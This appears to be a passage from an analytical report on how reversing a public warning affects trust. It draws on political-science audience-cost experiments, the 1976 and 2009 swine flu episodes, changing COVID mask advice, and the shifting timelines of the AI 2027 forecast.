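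Before she speaks, the scientist should consider the full 20-point loss of trust, because she may have to withdraw the warning later. Once she has spoken, silence is no longer an option, so only the five-point loss should affect whether she retreats. These figures are invented, and real ones could easily point the other way. If people admire those who warn, 70% might trust the scientist who stands firm, and retreating would then lower trust in her by 30 points.

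Critics tend to object to both the original forecast and the reversal. Gary Marcus, for example, objected to the original forecast in *AI 2027* at least as much as to Kokotajlo's change of mind. A drop in trust among people like him would be weak evidence of how much retreating harms a reputation, since they had not believed the warning.

A fair comparison has to include the risks of holding firm. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had shown that backing down was unpopular, but not whether it was more unpopular than going to war. In two large survey experiments, they measured approval of the president after every possible outcome of the crisis, including war. An AI forecaster who has stopped believing in his predicted date faces a similar choice. If he retreats now, he may lose some credibility, but if he holds firm until the date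 passes, he will probably have raised a false alarm. An experiment that compares him with a forecaster whose date is still years away will therefore make retreating look worse than it is.

### Backing out and backing in

Levy and colleagues point out that a leader can break his word by acting as well as by failing to act. They use the example of Abraham Lincoln, who promised in his 1861 inaugural address not to invade the Southern states but by the end of June was authorising an attack on Southern forces in Virginia. If people dislike inconsistency itself, they should punish a president who enters a war he promised to avoid, as well as one who avoids a war he threatened.

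In the summer of 2014, the researchers tested this online with 2,226 Americans. Everyone read that a country had invaded its neighbour. The president either said that the United States would stay out or threatened to send forces if the attack continued. The attack continued, and he either sent troops or didn't. The researchers avoided phrases such as "backed down" and "stood firm", which might have prompted a judgement, and they did not reveal how the intervention turned out. The table shows how many approved of the way the president handled the crisis.

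| First statement | Did not send troops | Sent troops |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | 51% | 41% |
| Threatened to intervene | 29% | 53% |

Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same action after making different statements. Presidents who sent no troops were 22 points less popular if they had threatened to send them, and presidents who sent troops were 12 points less popular if they had promised to stay out. The difference between these two losses was statistically significant. Dropping a threat resembles a retreat and breaking a promise to stay out resembles an escalation, so the result seems to suggest that retreating reduces a president's popularity more.

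The same four figures fit another account equally well. In this account, a president loses five points for making a threat whatever he does next, gains seven for sending troops, and loses 17 for changing course in either direction. Backing out then leaves him 22 points below a president who stays out as promised, because he loses points for both the threat and the change. Backing in leaves him only 12 points below a president who carries out a threat, because he loses points for the change but not for a threat. People would then dislike both reversals equally, and the whole ten-point gap would come from what Kertzer and Brutger call the belligerence cost. Because the table cannot distinguish between the two accounts, it is weak evidence that audiences mind a retreat in itself more than an escalation.

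Levy and colleagues' explanation is that people may hear a promise to stay out as applying only for now, whereas a president who makes a threat states what will trigger the response, so everyone can see when he fails to deliver. Statements about AI vary in the same way. Someone who has said only that today's systems are harmless can warn about next year's without contradicting himself, unlike someone who has said that AI will never be dangerous. If a warning includes a year, people can check it as easily as a threat with a stated trigger.

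Later evidence casts doubt on whether leaders lose support for backing in. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. Backing out of a threat again reduced support for the president, but people were no less supportive of a president who entered a war after promising to stay out than of one who behaved consistently. The preprint suggests that the importance of inconsistency may be overstated or may depend on the period or context. There is good evidence that people penalise leaders for abandoning a threat, but the evidence on backing in is conflicting. The original study alone is therefore not enough reason to assume that a person who escalates on AI will lose credibility.

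### Giving a reason for the change

Two groups in Levy and colleagues' study also read that the president had changed course because of new information about whether intervening was in America's interests, and that military experts agreed with his new position.

| | Approval with no reason given | Approval with new information | Approval of a consistent president who ended up doing the same |
|---|---|---|---|
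| Backed out of a threat | 29% | 65% | 51% |
| Backed into a war | 41% | 51% | 53% |

The reason more than offset the approval lost by the president who backed out, leaving him 14 points more popular than one who had stayed out from the start. It brought approval of the president who backed in to about the level of one who had carried out a threat.

An earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), which Levy and colleagues took as their model, found a similar but weaker result. Approval was 33% for a president who never got involved and 39% for one who made a threat and then backed down because of new information, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both studies suggest that a good reason can keep a leader from losing approval for backing out, but only the later one found a clear gain.

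Even that reward may have little to do with changing one's mind. People who read about the new information learned from an expert assessment that intervention would have been against America's interests, so they knew the president had made the right choice. People who read about the president who stayed out from the start didn't see this assessment, and some may have thought he should have intervened. If they had seen it, he might have been just as popular as the president who changed his mind.

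The experiment also made the reason unusually easy to accept. Respondents read, as fact, that the president had received new information, and nobody in the story disputed it. An AI forecaster who retreats has to present the new evidence himself, and his critics may call it an excuse. He can also seldom claim that the experts agree with him. In a smaller follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately and found that each reduced the penalty for inconsistency, with the intelligence doing slightly more. That is mildly encouraging for a forecaster who has new evidence but lacks the experts' agreement.

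Giving a reason raised approval by 36 points for the president who backed out, but by only ten for the one who backed in. This may be partly because people already assumed he had a reason. Among those who read no explanation, the share who thought the president had probably received new information was eight points higher when he entered a war than when he abandoned a threat. If audiences treat AI warnings in the same way, someone who becomes more worried will get more benefit of the doubt than someone who becomes less worried and doesn't say why, so the person who retreats has more to gain from publishing his reasons.

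### Competence and the speaker's word

Approval is a crude measure of credibility, since a person can disapprove of a speaker and still believe what he says next. Levy and colleagues came closer to measuring credibility by also asking whether the president was competent, whether he had hurt America's reputation, and whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future.

Backing out raised the share of unfavourable answers to all three questions by more than 30 points compared with staying out. Backing in raised the share who thought the president incompetent by only eight points and had little effect on views of America's reputation. But it raised the share who thought other countries would doubt America's future promises by more than 30 points. People apparently thought that a president could change course sensibly and still make his promises less credible. Citing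 new information only modestly reduced this loss of credibility for the president who backed in.

This is the closest any of the experiments on leaders comes to measuring the power to persuade later, but it is still not a close measure. Respondents guessed what foreign governments would believe and did not say whether they would believe the president themselves. The question was also about threats and promises, which state what a speaker intends to do. The finding therefore applies more readily to dropped commitments than to revised timelines, which don't commit the forecaster to anything.

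Nomikos thinks the experiments have mistaken the cost of seeming incompetent for the cost of being inconsistent. In his account of a study with Nicholas Sambanis, people mainly judge whether a leader is competent, meaning able to achieve the outcome the audience wants or expects. They estimated that apparent incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. When participants are told only that a president backed down or stayed out, they have to guess why, and their guesses affect how competent they think he is. Nomikos and Sambanis therefore told some participants whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When success seemed likely, people thought less of a president who had stayed out, so backing down looked less bad by comparison and the measured audience cost fell.

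On this view, an audience's reaction depends largely on whether it likes the speaker's new position. Nomikos argues that voters who never wanted a war will not punish a president for failing to start one. By the same reasoning, people who never wanted AI companies to slow down may welcome a retreat, and any anger may come from those who believed the original warning and acted on it. The White House adviser who felt misled when the date in *AI 2027* moved may belong to this second group, but one person's reaction is not enough to test the idea.

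Nomikos and Sambanis also gave some participants the usual story with a named foreign country's leader in place of the president, and they still found an audience cost. The usual explanation is that people punish an empty threat because it damages their own country's honour, but in that case Americans should not mind when a foreign leader makes one. Nomikos concludes that this explanation is wrong and that people have a general aversion to politicians who behave inconsistently. If he is right, the result also supports applying this research to AI, because the effect doesn't depend on national honour, which a scientist or campaign group doesn't put at risk by revising a warning. However, the leaders in the study were all politicians, and people may expect scientists to change their minds.

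### Projections that scientists reversed

The evidence about scientists that is closest to AI forecasting comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when early models relied on limited data. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. They studied projections of what would happen rather than advice on what people should do, such as the well-known change in mask guidance that year.

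Kreps and Kriner found that emphasising the uncertainty of a projection reduced trust in some contexts. Downplaying it could raise support in the short term, but later reversals in the projections could offset some of this benefit or even lower trust in science. If a reversal only offsets part of the gain, a scientist who sounded more certain than he was may still come out ahead. If it lowers trust below where it started, he would have done better to admit the uncertainty, and trust in other scientists may fall too, because people were judging science in general.

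The finding that stressing uncertainty can reduce trust is compatible with Caviola and colleagues' result that stating a probability protected the warner's reputation, because the two studies measured reactions at different times. Openness about uncertainty can reduce some people's trust when the warning is given and still protect the speaker's reputation if the warning turns out to be wrong.

Criticism of the science also undermined trust more when it came from leading Democrats than from leading Republicans. One possible reason is that Americans in 2020 expected Republicans to attack pandemic science and so learned less from it when they did. If so, a forecaster who retreats on AI would be hurt more by criticism from other safety researchers than by criticism from an industry lobbyist who has always called him an alarmist. This is a guess from a single finding in an unusually partisan dispute.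 But it points to a gap in the experiments on presidents, in which people read a neutral account of the reversal without hearing anyone else's opinion of it.

### Testing a reversal on AI

The numbers in these studies are not estimates of the reputational damage from an AI reversal. Most participants read one short story about an unnamed leader and gave their opinion at once. The leader's two statements were only a few sentences apart, so participants could not miss the inconsistency, whereas much of the real audience for an AI warning will miss it. These conditions probably exaggerate the damage. The experiments may understate it for a speaker who changes position several times, since the president in each story reversed himself only once.

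A more direct experiment would randomly assign people to read about an AI researcher who first calls the danger urgent or remote, and later keeps or reverses that view. In some of the reversals, the researcher would give a reason. Every group would read the same account of the evidence about the danger, as Nomikos's argument requires, because otherwise only the people who read about a retreat would learn that the danger had receded. Later versions could replace the researcher with a campaign group or a company, and the changed forecast with a dropped commitment.

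The most important part would come a few weeks later, when the same researcher issues a new warning and participants decide whether to act on it at their own expense, such as by giving up part of their payment to fund a safety test. Another group would hear that warning from a researcher with no history. If people who knew of a retreat thought less of the researcher but gave just as much, the retreat would have made him less popular without making his warnings less effective.

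## Public-health alarms and reversed advice

Health agencies have sometimes issued national alarms or reassurances and then publicly changed the message. These cases are more like AI warnings than storm warnings are, because the precautions were expensive and critics questioned officials' motives as well as their forecasts. They are harder to learn from than experiments because researchers seldom measured trust both before and after the message changed.

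### The epidemic that never came

Early in 1976, an influenza virus similar to that of the 1918 pandemic spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended that the government buy enough vaccine for the entire population. He argued in a memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Sencer and Millar (2006) recalled this argument when they defended the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March 1976.

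Vaccination began on 1 October. *Starting and Stopping*, part of Neustadt and Fineberg's (1978) inquiry into the programme, reports that more than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by 16 December. That was twice as many as had ever been vaccinated against one flu virus in a single season. Over the same months, only one new human case of swine flu appeared, in Missouri.

In November doctors in Minnesota reported that several vaccinated patients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. Reports from Alabama and New Jersey followed. CDC staff surveyed neurologists in 11 states, and the first results suggested that the vaccine raised the risk. Officials could not describe a risk of unknown size on a consent form, so they suspended the programme on 16 December, partly "in the interest of credibility", and the suspension effectively ended it.

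Later research supported their suspicion. In 2004 the Immunization Safety Review committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the 1976 risk at 7.6 times the normal risk, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. That would be about 450 extra cases among the 45 million people Sencer and Millar count as vaccinated. They argue that the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed this risk if swine flu had been spreading, but there was no epidemic, so the vaccine had no benefit to offset the risk.

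### A warning without a number

In *Reflections*, a later chapter of the inquiry, Neustadt and Fineberg trace much of the trouble to how officials described the danger. Almost everyone Sencer consulted thought a pandemic was less likely than not. Yet Sencer called it a strong possibility of unknown probability, and he and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give a numerical estimate, even to the president.

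Their refusal made it hard for Ford to reconsider. By July nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere, but he had no grounds for changing course while Cooper still told him that a pandemic was possible. If his advisers had estimated the probability at 20% in March, to take an invented figure, they could have lowered it to 5% in July, and he could have asked whether 5% still justified vaccinating everyone. Officials who issue a warning without a probability can't lower it gradually and have to either stand by it or abandon it.

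Some of the scientists did give estimates, but only as a favour to a colleague for an academic exercise. They were uncomfortable doing so and thought that precise numbers would encourage the public to misunderstand. Neustadt and Fineberg doubted that doctors would soon change their minds about giving estimates, so they suggested asking a question that one adviser had put to Sencer: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? If officials answer this publicly before they act, people know in advance what would justify a change of course and what the new course would be.

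Officials had also failed to account for the harm a false alarm could do. One scientist explained the advisory committee's logic with a four-cell table, much like the one forecasters use for tornado warnings. In it, only a pandemic without a vaccination programme counted as harmful to public health, while a programme without a pandemic counted as good. This makes the cost-loss ratio zero, so any chance of a pandemic, however small, justifies acting.

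Neustadt and Fineberg would have separated two decisions that Sencer combined. Manufacturers had to start making vaccine quickly, but vaccinations could wait for a visible trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. Sencer and Millar reply that health officials feared the disease would by then be spreading faster than they could vaccinate. Some sceptics told the inquiry that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of the virus's return. The epidemic never came, so nobody knows who was right. Campaigners who propose restricting AI only after an agreed danger sign face the same problem, because their plan works only if enough time remains to act once the sign appears.

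### What the swine flu programme cost

Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that CDC had lost credibility for some years, and that people would almost surely accuse it of crying wolf when it next promoted a new form of preventive medicine. They quoted a television network's science reporter, who said that CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists considered above suspicion and that it had "lost its innocence". Begley (1977) likewise wrote in *The Failure of the 1976 Swine Influenza Immunization Program* that the programme had increased mistrust of immunisation and of government health programmes generally. These judgements were informed, but they were not based on measurements of public trust before and after the programme.

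Polls don't settle whether the 1976 swine flu campaign made Americans less willing to be vaccinated. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* reports that 53% of Americans planned to get a swine flu shot in August 1976, whereas only 15% planned to get a flu shot in 1979. These figures are hard to compare because in 1976 the government was urging every adult to be vaccinated against a feared pandemic, and in 1979 it was mainly addressing people at high risk from ordinary flu. By about 1999, some 65% of Americans aged 65 and over were getting a flu vaccine. That share might have been higher without the events of 1976, but lasting damage on the scale that critics feared should have been easier to see.

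The vaccination figures from that autumn are also hard to explain by lost trust alone. On 11 October three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, but nine states briefly stopped vaccinating and television networks covered the story for days. Afterwards, fewer people told pollsters they intended to get the shot. Yet 2.4 million people were vaccinated that week, and 6.4 million in the second week of November, as more states got their programmes going. Pittsburgh itself vaccinated nearly 43% of its adults, compared with about 10% in Houston. Neustadt and Fineberg suspected that much depended on whether a local official believed in the threat and could organise a response.

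The programme also raised doubts about officials' honesty. Four days after the suspension, an opinion article in the *New York Times* blamed the programme on political expediency and health officials' self-interest. Sencer and Millar came to think that the president's press conference and televised vaccination had been mistakes, because both events made a medical decision look like an election-year political one.

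Individuals fared differently. The new administration dismissed Sencer in February 1977. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist, had warned of a possible pandemic in the *New York Times* a year earlier and then argued for immediate vaccination. He was still defending that position 30 years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, as a recognised authority on the subject. Two careers are too few to generalise from, but an official who spends public money on a warning plausibly has more to lose than a scientist who only gives one.

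### The pandemic that was milder than expected

On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza virus, also called swine flu. Governments ordered millions of doses of vaccine, many of which arrived after infections had peaked. The virus did spread around the world, so the declaration was not strictly a false alarm, but the illness was much less serious than people had expected, and many countries were left with unwanted vaccine.

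Some critics accused WHO of exaggeration. According to Inside Story, two senior Canadian doctors complained that WHO had loosened its definition of a pandemic, so that the virus no longer had to be completely new or cause widespread severe disease. They said a virus that met only the looser definition had appeared almost immediately. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German expert on risk communication, objected to WHO's estimate that two billion people were likely to catch H1N1. In *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), he said the estimate had no scientific basis and that "uncertainty was not communicated".

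Cohen and Carter reported that scientists who wrote WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from it, and that WHO had never publicly disclosed this. An accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, criticized WHO for also keeping secret the names of the 16 people who had advised it on when to declare the pandemic. The declaration had triggered vaccine contracts around the world.

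Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, replied within days in a letter quoted in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010): "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making." But she conceded that WHO needed tighter rules on its relations with industry (CIDRAP, *WHO director replies to BMJ critique of pandemic actions*, 2010). She answered the charge that she had caused unjustified fear by saying that her announcement had drawn attention to the number of deaths so far, KFF reported.

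Her denial could be entirely true and still fail to restore trust. An adviser may take a company's money and give the same advice he would have given without it. But when he and WHO do not disclose the payment, outsiders cannot tell whether an overestimate was an honest mistake or the result of the payment, and discovering the payment makes the second explanation more believable.

Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012), in *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, had planned to survey people in Switzerland about bird flu, but H1N1 broke out while the first questionnaires were coming back in spring 2009. A year later, 602 of the same people answered again. Their average trust had fallen for seven of the eight institutions surveyed, most for WHO, the pharmaceutical industry and medical organisations.

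The survey had no comparison group, because everyone in Switzerland had lived through the same events. In 2010, the researchers asked half the participants about trust in the handling of H1N1 and the other half about the handling of bird flu, and the answers did not differ. The loss of trust was therefore not confined to the disease that had proved milder than feared. An emergency can also temporarily raise trust in the authorities, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. People who answered the first survey after the outbreak had begun were slightly more trusting than those who answered before it, and their trust later fell a little more.

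Cohen and Carter published their investigation in June 2010, when the second round of the survey was almost over, so it can explain little of the decline. But similar accusations were already circulating. *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France* describes a heated French controversy in 2009 over the cost of the vaccination campaign, alarmist official messages, advisers' conflicts of interest and the safety of the vaccine. Only 8% of the French population was vaccinated. Because these complaints arose together, nobody can say how much of the decline was due to exaggeration and how much to suspected corruption.

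Low uptake in 2009 is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect. Bangerter and colleagues cite research in which people who thought the outbreak was exaggerated were less likely to take the recommended precautions. Some of them may have decided, without distrusting anyone, that a mild illness did not justify taking a new vaccine. Evidence of a cry-wolf effect would have to come from how people responded to later warnings. In the United States, adult flu vaccination stayed between 40% and 50% in the following years, according to Marist Poll, so the episode caused no obvious collapse there.

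### Advice on masks

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials reversed their advice in the opposite direction. In early 2020, officials in several countries said healthy people did not need masks, but within months they were recommending them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its advice again in 2021.

| Period | CDC's advice | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Masks only for the ill and people caring for them | |
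| Later in 2020 | Cloth masks for everyone | Escalation |
| By June 2021 | No masks indoors for vaccinated people | Retreat |
| By September 2021 | Masks indoors for everyone | Escalation |

People could explain the change in mask advice in two ways. One was that scientists had learned more about how the virus spread, in particular that people without symptoms could pass it on. In that case, officials had been honest and at worst mistaken. The other was that officials had known all along that masks were useful but had said otherwise because hospitals were short of them. That would make the original advice a deception, even if its purpose was to protect doctors and nurses.

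In *Face mask uptake in the absence of mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers interviewed Swiss residents in April and October 2020. Several participants thought the claim that masks were useless had been an excuse for the shortage. This weakened their trust in the government and their belief in masks. "You don't know, does it help, or does it not?" one asked. Officials may have made it harder to persuade people to wear masks later by giving a false or incomplete reason for their first advice.

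*COVID-19 and Masking Disparities*, a study of comments on CDC's Facebook page, found a similar reaction on a smaller scale. About 7% of the posts expressed fury that CDC had apparently contradicted itself. Some of the angriest people had never believed the original advice and had worn masks from the start. One wrote that "red flags went up" when the government said masks were unnecessary. These people were already doing what CDC eventually asked of everyone, but they trusted the agency less. Data on mask use alone would have missed this loss of trust, and their distrust might have been wrongly taken as a sign that they would go without masks.

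People who comment on an agency's page are not typical of the public, and 7% is a small share. The studies of social media also provide little evidence of why opinion changed. *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic and Potential Harm* analysed the language of tweets around CDC's changes to its mask advice. Tweets about masks were more positive than other tweets about COVID-19 after CDC recommended masks in 2020, and more negative after it relaxed that advice in 2021. People on Twitter therefore seem to have welcomed the escalation more than the retreat, though the share of tweets expressing trust was lower after both changes. But a hostile tweet may be aimed at neighbours who refuse to wear masks rather than at CDC, and by 2021 people had many other reasons to be angry.

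*Endorsements vs. information* recounts that CDC returned to stricter advice in 2021 after the Delta variant caused a surge in cases. Anyone could follow the surge in the news, so CDC could point to a visible change since its last advice. In the first reversal, in early 2020, much of what had changed was inside the agencies, in what officials knew and how many masks they had, and the public had to take their word for it. Unlike the president in the experiments by Levy and colleagues, officials in 2020 could not count on people accepting their reason as fact.

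None of these studies measured whether the reversal itself made people less likely to wear masks. *Brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* came closer to isolating a cause. According to the title, drawing attention to the changes did harm, and a short warning beforehand that guidance might change overcame it. If officials had said in February 2020 that masks might help, that hospitals needed them first and that the advice would probably change, they would have had much less to explain in April.

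### Trust since the pandemic

Confidence in vaccination has been more volatile in several countries since COVID-19, according to *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust*, a review published in July 2026. It mainly argues that vaccine hesitancy increasingly reflects distrust of institutions as well as doubts about particular vaccines, and that this distrust may last years or even decades. Most of the primary-care doctors interviewed for *Building on Vaccine Confidence in the Aftermath of the Pandemic* (2026) said that patients had become harder to persuade. The doctors saw doubts about COVID-19 vaccines spreading to flu, pneumonia and even childhood vaccines. Flu vaccination in the United States also fell in the early 2020s, especially among children.

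According to the 2026 review, reversed advice was one cause of the decline in trust, since people faulted agencies for revising guidance as the evidence changed, but others also cultivated distrust for political advantage. Americans of both parties heard CDC change its advice on masks, so the change alone cannot explain why trust would fall further in one party than in the other. Politicians and commentators told people how to interpret the change, and Kreps and Kriner found with pandemic projections that the effect of criticism depends on which party it comes from. The harm a reversal does may therefore depend largely on whether anyone exploits it.

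The pandemic would probably have strained trust in officials even if they had never changed their advice. People lost relatives and jobs, schools closed, and many had to be vaccinated to keep working. Someone who resents a vaccine mandate may well cite the reversal on masks when asked why she distrusts the CDC, because it is the easiest example to remember. To isolate the effect of reversals, researchers would need to compare populations that were otherwise similar and went through the same pandemic, one with steady advice and one with changing advice. Countries differed in how often they changed their advice, but they also differed in deaths, restrictions and politics.

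### Tired or unconvinced

One of the doctors interviewed in 2026 attributed patients' reluctance about a newer vaccine to "the whole fatigue with respiratory viruses". Fatigue differs from disbelief, since a person may fully believe a warning and still be worn out by the precautions it involves.

The British government took the idea seriously in March 2020. Chris Whitty, its chief medical officer, said on 9 March that if restrictions began too early, people would "understandably get fatigued" and find them hard to sustain. Italy locked down that day and most of western Europe soon followed, but Britain waited until 23 March. One prominent epidemiologist later estimated that acting a week earlier would have saved 20,000 lives. In *Behavioral Fatigue*, Harvey (2020) reports that he and 680 other behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence behind the idea, and that no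 official or advisory group admitted to being its source.

Harvey argues that fatigue, if it were real, should resemble a tired muscle. People would feel exhausted, become less able to comply the longer or harder they had tried, and recover after a rest. People who stop complying because they miss their friends, or because they think the danger has passed, are not fatigued in this sense.

The best-known evidence of fatigue comes from 13 surveys of Hong Kong residents during the 2009 pandemic. They gradually did less social distancing, as fatigue would predict, but kept up hygiene measures such as wearing face masks. Their worry about infection declined along with the distancing, so they may have relaxed because they were less afraid. Two Canadian studies of the 2003 SARS outbreak found signs of lasting caution instead. Some people stayed in quarantine past their release date, and nurses who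 had spent longer in quarantine avoided more contact with patients a year later, though the nurses may have lost enthusiasm for their work.

Harvey also considers "evacuation fatigue", in which people stop leaving home after several false alarms. Some may find evacuating exhausting, while others may have concluded that an evacuation order means less danger than they once thought, which is the cry-wolf effect. People who are exhausted need a rest or an easier task, but those who doubt the warnings need better evidence. If a lockdown is lifted and then reimposed, the break should help tired people comply again, but it should make no difference to people who have stopped believing the warnings, or even confirm their doubts.

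Disbelief is probably a greater danger than fatigue for people who warn about AI, since most people who hear the warnings have never had to do anything burdensome about them. Fatigue is more likely among the campaigners, officials and engineers who have worked under one urgent deadline after another. Harvey's review gives little support for withholding warnings to save the public's energy, but its conclusion that behavioural fatigue "is not a real phenomenon" is too strong. Harvey found the direct evidence insufficient either way, and was writing in the first year of a pandemic whose restrictions continued long afterwards.

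## AI 2027: a forecast that moved later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project has published and dated nearly every change in its forecasts, which makes *AI 2027* the best-documented reversal on AI. The forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so the case also allows a rough comparison of how people reacted to each shift by the same forecasters.

### The title and the forecast

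Kokotajlo and colleagues released AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. They predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, and described one way this might happen. In the scenario, AI systems take over coding and then AI research, and each generation builds a more capable successor. People slow AI development in one ending and race ahead in the other. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

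When the team began drafting in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, but 2027 was still his mode and the team kept it in the title. Scott Alexander, a co-author, announced the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He called the scenario an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly.

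A few weeks later, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained why their medians were later than their modes. A market crash, a war over Taiwan or public unrest could each delay AI. If each has an independent 30% chance of happening, there is a 66% chance that at least one will, but a story made up of the most likely events will leave out all three.

The team's method may have made the scenario faster still. They wrote one period, asked what would come next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Suppose a project needs three breakthroughs in a row, each with the same chance of arriving in any month of work and an average wait of a year. The most likely month for each breakthrough is the first month of work on it, so a writer who always picks the most likely next step will have all three within a few months. But the most likely time for the whole project is about two years, and the median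 is about two years and eight months.

Readers of the supporting forecasts got something like the hedged warning in the earlier worked example, but people who heard only the title got the confident one. The team wanted the story to be concrete because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and the concreteness evidently helped it spread. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and in May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview. A title covering the whole range of dates might have attracted far fewer readers, but it would have given them less reason to feel misled later.

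### How the dates moved

The table shows median dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland, the two authors with the longest published records. "Automated coding" is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Automated coding, Kokotajlo | Automated coding, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland |
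|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | – | – | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
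| November 2026 | – | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Lifland's 2030 date is for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the one the project adopted later. Both authors said their medians had moved a year and a half earlier by April 2026, so the AGI dates for that month are their previous medians minus that amount. The November range covers everyone who wrote that update.

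Kokotajlo's AGI forecast moved substantially later during 2025. In January he thought AGI was about two and a half years away, and a year later he thought it was almost five. His expected date had moved by more than the year that had passed, so the year's evidence must have made him think AGI was harder to reach than he had believed. But his forecast had moved earlier by a much larger amount before *AI 2027* made him well known. According to the AI Futures Project, his median was probably around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and by November 2020 he gave a 50% chance of passing the "point of no return" by 2030.

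In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues announced earlier dates with the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They relied mainly on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. New models had kept to a fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four.

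After seeing Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the horizon he thought automated coding would require, from three years at 80% reliability to one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this judgement alone brought his date forward by roughly six months. The rest of the change depended more directly on measurements. A sceptic can therefore accept the measurements and still reject a good part of the escalation.

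Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that the speed-up minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies were working twice as fast with AI, that this excess doubled every five months, and that automated coding would need a speed-up of 20 times. The wait in months is then

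5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

which gives May 2028, close to his April forecast. If the present speed-up were only 1.04 times, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give spring 2030. The authors wrote that their dates had become only slightly earlier but that they felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, they revised the forecast sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's whole human research staff, would arrive before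 2029. Now all the authors expected it in 2027.

By the project's own probabilities, this was a worse miss than anything behind the January headlines, and the model had erred by predicting progress that was too slow. METR's estimate was very uncertain, though, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical pace. If it were near the bottom of that range, the August forecast would look much less mistaken and the November one would probably be too early. The authors said they had rushed the update and might have made modelling errors, but they thought it very unlikely that these undermined the main conclusions.

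### Faults in the model

Some of the shift to later dates came from correcting the forecasters' own work. Soon after publication, the critic Peter Johnson complained that one version of the timelines model predicted AGI within a few years almost regardless of AI's starting ability, even from "a sloth with an abacus". The model allowed time horizons to grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months. Such a curve reaches any level of ability by a fixed date, and a lower starting point delays it very little.

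Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that they had implemented the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should make it clearer how heavily it influenced their conclusions. But they defended such growth as a real possibility, and said that a second method, which they trusted more, depended on it much less.

A pseudonymous critic, titotal, then examined the forecast's code and argued that the assumed curve had little empirical support. titotal had at first been content to wait for the predictions to fail, but looked more closely as the scenario kept spreading. Many people took the scenario seriously because of the research behind it, so the critique bears on its credibility. If the model mostly reproduced its authors' assumptions, the research gave the scenario more authority than it should have.

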